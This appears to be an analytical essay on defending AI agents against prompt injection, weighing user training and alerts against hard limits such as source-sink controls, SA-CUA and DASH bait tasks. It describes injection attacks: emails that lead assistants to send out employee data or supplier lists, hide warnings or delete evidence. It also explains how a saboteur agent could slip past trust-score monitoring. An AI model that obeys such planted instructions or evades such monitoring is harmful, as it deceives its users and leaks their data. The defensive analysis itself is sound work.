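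These organisations responded mainly by checking AI tools more carefully. The share with a process for assessing a tool's security before deploying it rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Of all the organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. They also used AI for cybersecurity in 77% of cases, most often to detect phishing. The figures don't show how many tools or permissions the organisations refused, and a firm with an assessment process can still approve nearly everything. The report came out in January 2026, so it can't reflect the events of that summer.

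OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in is a clearer case of an incident reducing activity, though it involved a developer restricting its own work rather than a customer giving up an AI system. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In late September, six leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary safety principles that involve independent auditors. Reuters noted that the agreement includes no stated consequences for companies that don't comply.

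### Why rising use doesn't settle the dispute

People can use AI without trusting it, so neither rising use nor falling trust is enough to show whether attacks drive people away from AI or reduce their trust in it. In March 2026, 51% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most of the time. At least 30% had therefore used it for research without trusting its information most of the time. The same calculation gives at least 15% for April 2025.

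Some of these people may have little choice. Employers can require staff to use AI tools, and search engines place AI summaries above their results. In the US, 60% of adults told Pew they read these summaries. If 15 in every 100 people start using AI only because their employers require it, use rises by 15 percentage points even though nobody has changed their mind about whether to trust it.

Others may trust themselves to use AI safely. In the Morning Consult survey, Americans had a net trust of +16 in themselves to use AI responsibly and −14 in AI companies. The ABC poll was similarly split, with 57% calling AI bad for society but 50% calling it good for them personally. This confidence may be misplaced. In the HAT-Lab experiment, participants who felt sure they could spot an AI's mistakes were no better at noticing attacks, so people who distrust AI companies but trust their own judgment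 can still be deceived.

Falling trust has many possible causes besides attacks. Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. In the Morning Consult survey, people most often associated AI companies with misinformation (39%) and threats to jobs (38%).

Incidents may also have reduced use, but by less than other forces increased it. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who learned of an incident with similar people who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees at two firms approve 80% of their AI assistants' drafts without opening the source. One firm discovers an attack and its rate falls to 60%, while the other firm's rate rises to 85% as people get used to the tool. The attack has then reduced unchecked approval by about 25 points, but comparing the first firm before and after the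 attack would show a drop of only 20. The number of drafts the assistants wrote might not differ between the firms if both required staff to use them.

Such a study would need to continue for months after the discovery and record which tasks were affected. If employees also stopped relying on the assistant for tasks that it did well and that the attack never touched, and this lasted, that would support the view that the main damage is lost trust. Records from before the discovery would test the other view. If that view is right, attackers succeeded more often, and for longer, with employees who approved drafts without reading them.

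## Alert people or restricted machines: what protects a team better

If attackers do best against people who approve an AI's work without reading it, one defence is to try to help people judge that work better through training, warnings and well-placed pauses. Li and colleagues, who ran the HAT-Lab experiment, see the user as the last line of defence. They argue that agents have to handle material from strangers, and that no technical safeguard is fully reliable in that setting.

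Many of the engineers who build and secure agents accept this premise but draw a different conclusion. They expect that an attacker will sometimes fool the agent and that the person supervising it will sometimes miss this, so they restrict what a fooled agent can do. A firm can both train its staff and restrict its software, but each takes time and money, and the two camps disagree about which should stop an attack that has already fooled the agent.

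### Warnings that interrupt

Li and colleagues gave each HAT-Lab participant one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small icon and reminder beside every reply from the agent, or an alert that stopped the participant's work when the agent produced something suspicious and stayed until they acknowledged it. These warnings matched what participants said they wanted, since 61.1% asked for real-time warnings and 55.8% for periodic reminders.

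More intrusive warnings worked better, but even the best left three-quarters of attacks unnoticed. Participants noticed something unusual in 8.6% of tasks with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. They correctly identified the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

The alert helped most where checking was easy.

| Task | Noticed something, disclaimer | Noticed something, alert |
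|---|---|---|
| Answer a question using web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Review and answer email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare ways to travel | 7.9% | 15% |

A participant could check a letter by rereading it, but had to look up a rival company's fare to catch the inflated price. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and leave them with an easy check. The email result may have another cause, because the agent had deleted the evidence and left little to check. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 50% is about ten people and 15% about three.

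Every HAT-Lab task contained an attack, so participants had little chance to grow tired of false alarms. In an office, where attacks are rare, false alerts could outnumber real ones and people might learn to ignore them.

Warnings can also backfire by increasing trust among people who miss the attack. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the platform's pleasantness at 4.59 on average, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed something (p = 0.007). Li and colleagues treat the group's high ratings as evidence that users welcome useful interruptions. But the higher ratings came from the people the alert had failed to help, so a firm that chose warnings by user satisfaction could easily choose badly.

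### Practising on staged attacks

Li and colleagues also propose a "security flight simulator", in which people experience a harmless attack and learn from it. Their evidence is that more than 90% of participants who noticed an attack, and had seen the reminder or the alert, said they would be more cautious in future. In the introduction they attribute this figure to "deceived users", but in the results section they limit it to the minority of participants who had noticed something.

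The figure also records what people said they intended to do, minutes after the experiment had shown them why they should be careful. Such statements are weak evidence of later behaviour, since participants who said beforehand that they often double-checked AI were no better at noticing attacks. The programmers who fixed more silent defects after seeing their early results are better evidence that experience helps, although nobody was attacking them. Neither experiment retested people weeks later.

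### Assistants that respond to trust

Another way to help people is to change what the assistant shows them based on how much they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI.

Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Arguing for the AI's answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause also made them less likely to accept wrong answers, but it didn't make them more willing to accept right ones.

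The experiments did not include an attacker. In the main experiments, a simulated assistant was right 71% or 64% of the time, depending on the version, and made its mistakes at random. The findings held when a real language model gave the advice, but it was not set up to mislead anyone. An attacker could choose which answer to falsify and attach high confidence to it.

An attacker who compromises the assistant could also make it leave out the counter-arguments or write weak ones, so separate software would have to supply them. The method also requires a measure of how much the person trusts the AI. The researchers could not infer this accurately from behaviour, so they had to ask participants after every problem. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas an analyst who pays a forged invoice may not find out for weeks.

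### Expecting the machine to be fooled

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses a term for fraud against people when it defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains what this means for defence.

Early injections could be as crude as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia page, and models often followed them. As models became better at resisting this, attackers began adding a plausible story to their instructions. OpenAI cites an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It posed as a follow-up to a real conversation at work, mixed routine chores with a request to submit an employee's details to an outside address, and claimed the assistant had permission to do this.

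The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, far above the 3% success rate in the public injection contest. But the 50% figure covers only one attack paired with one request, and OpenAI doesn't say how many trials the test included. The user told ChatGPT to read and check every source in the day's email that might concern new employees. This broad request matters because it sent the assistant looking for the kind of material the attacker had planted.

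Companies often try to stop such emails with a filter that classifies incoming text as malicious or harmless. OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. HAT-Lab's alert has the same problem, since something has to recognise a suspicious output before the alert can appear.

OpenAI instead treats the agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten her, and her employer expects her to be fooled now and then, so it caps the refunds each customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails. The cap works even if a liar convinces her, because it doesn't depend on her judgement.

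OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, an established method in software security, to decide where to put limits. A source is any way an outsider can influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For the analyst's assistant, the sources include incoming emails and attached invoices, and the sinks include sending messages and making payments. An engineer traces each path from source to sink and puts a control on it. An email that can only affect how the assistant sorts newsletters needs much less protection than an invoice that can trigger a payment.

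OpenAI's Safe Url control checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, and Safe Url handles the rest. It gives no figures for either claim.

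When Safe Url asks for confirmation, the user has to decide. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI tells users to check such requests carefully and to give agents narrow instructions. Attackers can make approval prompts misleading, so careful reading isn't always enough. Unlike a confirmation request, a block protects the user even if she isn't paying attention.

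### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as Fortune (2025) reported. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar view the same month. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with the much older SQL injection attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

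In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly built site runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the database its instructions and the visitor's text separately, so that it never treats the text as a command, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and text.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor fit for one. This also suggests a weakness in OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to social engineering, which The Decoder calls misleading. A clerk who falls for a stranger's scam still knows the message didn't come from her manager, but a model can lose that distinction.

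David C recommends limits that ordinary software enforces and the model can't override. One rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While the analyst's assistant reads a stranger's email, it could do only what the analyst would let the stranger do. He also advises logging what the agent does, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may expose them.

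Official advice has moved in the same direction. The NCSC advises organisations to give agents the least access they need for the shortest time, and never unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with international partners, recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC added interim advice on isolating agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. All three pieces of guidance call for human oversight as well as restrictions.

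### What strict limits cost

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, October 2026) presents SA-CUA, a defence for agents that look at a computer screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. It shows how far limits on such agents can go and what users give up. These agents are hard to restrict because the same click can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, and because one screen can mix a company's own buttons with text from strangers.

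SA-CUA splits the work between two language models. The planner decides what to do, but software hides from it every part of the screen that an outsider might have written. A second model sees the whole screen but can't act. When the planner needs something from a hidden area, such as an email address, the second model extracts it and the software keeps it hidden from the planner. The planner can use that address for an important action only after the software has checked it against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the user's contact book. An attacker can make the check fail, but can't get an address of their choosing through it.

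The researchers ran the same tests with and without SA-CUA. In each cell, the first figure is for the language model Qwen3.8-27B as planner, and the second is for GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Test | Unprotected agent | With SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded: agent could do its task without reading the injection | 4.8%, 7.1% | 0%, 0% |
| Attack succeeded: injection mixed with instructions the agent needed | 46.2%, 38.5% | 0%, 0% |
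| Attack succeeded: injection swapped one value, such as a recipient | 43.6%, 38.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Task completed, no attack: general computer work | 58.3%, 58.3% | 30.6%, 38.9% |
| Task completed, no attack: websites | 90.9%, 91.9% | 50.5%, 49.5% |

The researchers tested a fixed set of attacks, so the zeros don't show how SA-CUA would fare against an attacker who had studied it. Its design is a stronger argument for its safety, because false text can't influence the check. SA-CUA's caution explains much of the lost work. On 160 screens the researchers labelled by hand, it let through no free text that an outsider could have written, but it hid 62% to 77% of the content that was safe to show. Successful tasks took 7.5 times as much text processing as usual, or 4.2 times when the system could reuse earlier work.

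Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack that would succeed 38.5% of the time, and SA-CUA completes 42 fewer harmless tasks in every 100, as GPT-5.6-Luna did on websites. About 1,100 harmless tasks then go uncompleted for each successful attack prevented. If a person can finish each of those for £5 of her time, the protection saves money only when a successful attack would cost more than about £5,500, as a forged invoice plausibly could.

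A better model may need less protection. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest attacks against two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from an address resembling a colleague's, and sent a sales report to the impostor. Ten attacks are too few to show that a model is secure, since one that falls for a quarter of them on average would still resist all ten about once in 18 tries.

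SA-CUA also leaves two important gaps. It doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information in public. And its rules cover what the agent does but not its final reply, which may contain unchecked text from a stranger, so an attacker could still mislead the user.

### Setting traps for a compromised teammate

Limits reduce the harm a compromised agent can do, but they don't identify the agent. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, propose finding it with bait tasks, which look like ordinary work but have answers that only a command centre knows. In their imagined team, unmanned ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI agent classifies the pictures, and a human analyst handles uncertain cases. A vehicle might be sent to photograph an object that the command centre has planted, and the analyst might be given an image that others have already checked. If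 a member fails a bait task, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

Wan and colleagues used a working image classifier for the AI but simulated the mission, the attacks and the analyst, with 100 runs for each version of the system. Trials with real operators are still to come. They set the chance of a successful attack at 30% for a vehicle, 10% for the AI and 5% for the analyst, so the results depend on the assumption that people are the hardest members of the team to compromise. HAT-Lab's results give little reason to think people are that hard to fool.

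The paper's abstract reports that DASH keeps mission success at about 80% under high attack rates, eight times the baseline, but the detailed results give about 70% at the highest attack rate and the conclusion gives about 60%. The 80% figure better fits a different test, in which Wan and colleagues made every team member easier to compromise but kept the attack rate at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that test, DASH succeeded in just over 80% of missions and the baseline in about 10%. DASH still beat the alternatives in every comparison of mission success. The conclusion puts the extra operating cost at 20 to 30%.

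DASH decides whom to test by giving each member a trust score, which is a number computed from its record rather than anybody's belief:

*T* = (*C* + 10) / (*N* + 10) × exp(−0.001*t*).

Here *N* is the number of tasks since the last successful test, *C* is the number of those tasks whose result matched the teammates', and *t* is the time elapsed. The command centre sets a bait task when *T* falls below 0.3.

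This works well against a member that misbehaves constantly. If its results never match, its score falls below 0.3 after about 23 tasks, counting one unit of time per task. But a saboteur that spoils one task in 20 would reach the threshold after about 1,150 tasks, barely sooner than an honest member, which would reach it after about 1,200. The saboteur would then probably pass, because it behaves properly 19 times out of 20, and passing restores its score to the maximum. An assistant that an attacker has told to misreport one supplier's invoices would be even harder to catch, unless the bait happened to involve that supplier.

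### Harm that each defence misses

Restrictions on an agent can't prevent every attack described so far. In seven of HAT-Lab's nine tasks, the harm came from something the agent wrote or recommended, such as a biased ranking of candidates, which required no special permission. The people who pasted a planted command into their Macs had no compromised assistant to restrict. Limits on the assistant would not have stopped the postmark-mcp connector either, because the connector itself copied the emails.

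Alert people can't prevent every attack either. Even a suspicious user would have had little to notice in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and some of the Air Force officers relied too much on an alarm that stayed silent. Training is most useful when the deception reaches people in a form they can check. Limits on the agent are most useful when it acts on the attacker's behalf.

### An assistant that handles invoices

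Suppose the analyst's assistant reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. The two defences would respond differently to four attacks.

| What happens | Trained analyst with alerts | Restricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice gives new bank details for a known supplier | Sees the old and new details side by side and phones the supplier on its usual number | Can pay only accounts already on file, so the payment waits |
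| A genuine supplier inflates its bill | May catch it by opening the order | Stops any payment above the order or a set limit, but lets smaller overcharges through |
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant omit the bank's warnings | Probably sees nothing wrong | Still obeys the payment rules, but the warnings stay hidden unless the bank can also reach her another way |
| A hidden instruction tells the assistant to send out the supplier list | Probably sees nothing wrong | Can write only to approved addresses, so the list stays inside the firm |

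The two positions differ least on the first attack, because both lead to a phone call. Ordinary software can easily detect changed bank details, so the alert doesn't depend on judging whether the email is malicious. But if the analyst is too busy to call, she can click to acknowledge the alert and the payment goes out, whereas the restriction keeps the money in the account until someone has confirmed the new details.

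The restriction also determines how many invoices she has to check carefully. If 20 of the month's 1,000 invoices contain new bank details and each check takes ten minutes, she spends a little over three hours on them. She can manage that, but she couldn't give the same attention to all 1,000. If tighter rules made the assistant hold 300 invoices, she would need 50 hours and would probably start approving them unread, which is the problem the restriction was meant to solve.

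A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an attacker could send ten small invoices instead of one large one. The firm would need to limit the total paid to each supplier, much as OpenAI's imaginary employer limits refunds to each customer.

For this job, the evidence supports relying on restrictions first and using people for the exceptions. Even with HAT-Lab's best warning, people still missed most attacks, and a rule about bank accounts doesn't depend on anyone noticing one. This case is weaker for a job such as choosing between candidates, where the risk is the assistant's advice and no payment rule applies.

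### A trial that would compare them

Nobody appears to have tested the two defences against each other on the same work. Researchers could randomly assign accounts teams to four groups that use the same invoice assistant:

- The first has the firm's usual instructions and nothing else.
- The second has practice attacks every few months, plus alerts that show what has changed and how to check it.
- The third has an assistant that can pay only approved accounts, up to fixed totals.
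- The fourth has both.

The trial should assign whole teams to each defence, because colleagues warn each other. As in the workplace study proposed earlier, specialists would plant harmless attacks over six months, but this trial would include all four kinds. Researchers would record both reliance and reported trust. Some specialists should know which defence they face, because a real attacker would adapt to it. If the attacks were independent, about 80 in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between HAT-Lab's disclaimer and its alert (8.6% against 25%). Mistakes tend to cluster within teams, so the trial would need more.

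The main measure should be the total cost to the firm, including the money that would have been lost to forged invoices, the value of leaked information, late payments to genuine suppliers and the staff's time. Researchers would have to set a price for each of these beforehand, because a firm that counts only stolen money will always prefer the tighter limits.

If the third group lost as little as the fourth, training and alerts would add no protection beyond the limits, at least for invoices. If the second group did as well as the third with fewer late payments, the case for relying on alert people would be much stronger than it is now. The month-by-month results would also matter, since people may click through a warning by the sixth month even if it worked in the first.

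Staff in the restricted groups might also get tired of waiting and pay some suppliers by hand, bypassing the limits. The researchers would have to count those payments too, or the restrictions would look safer than they are.
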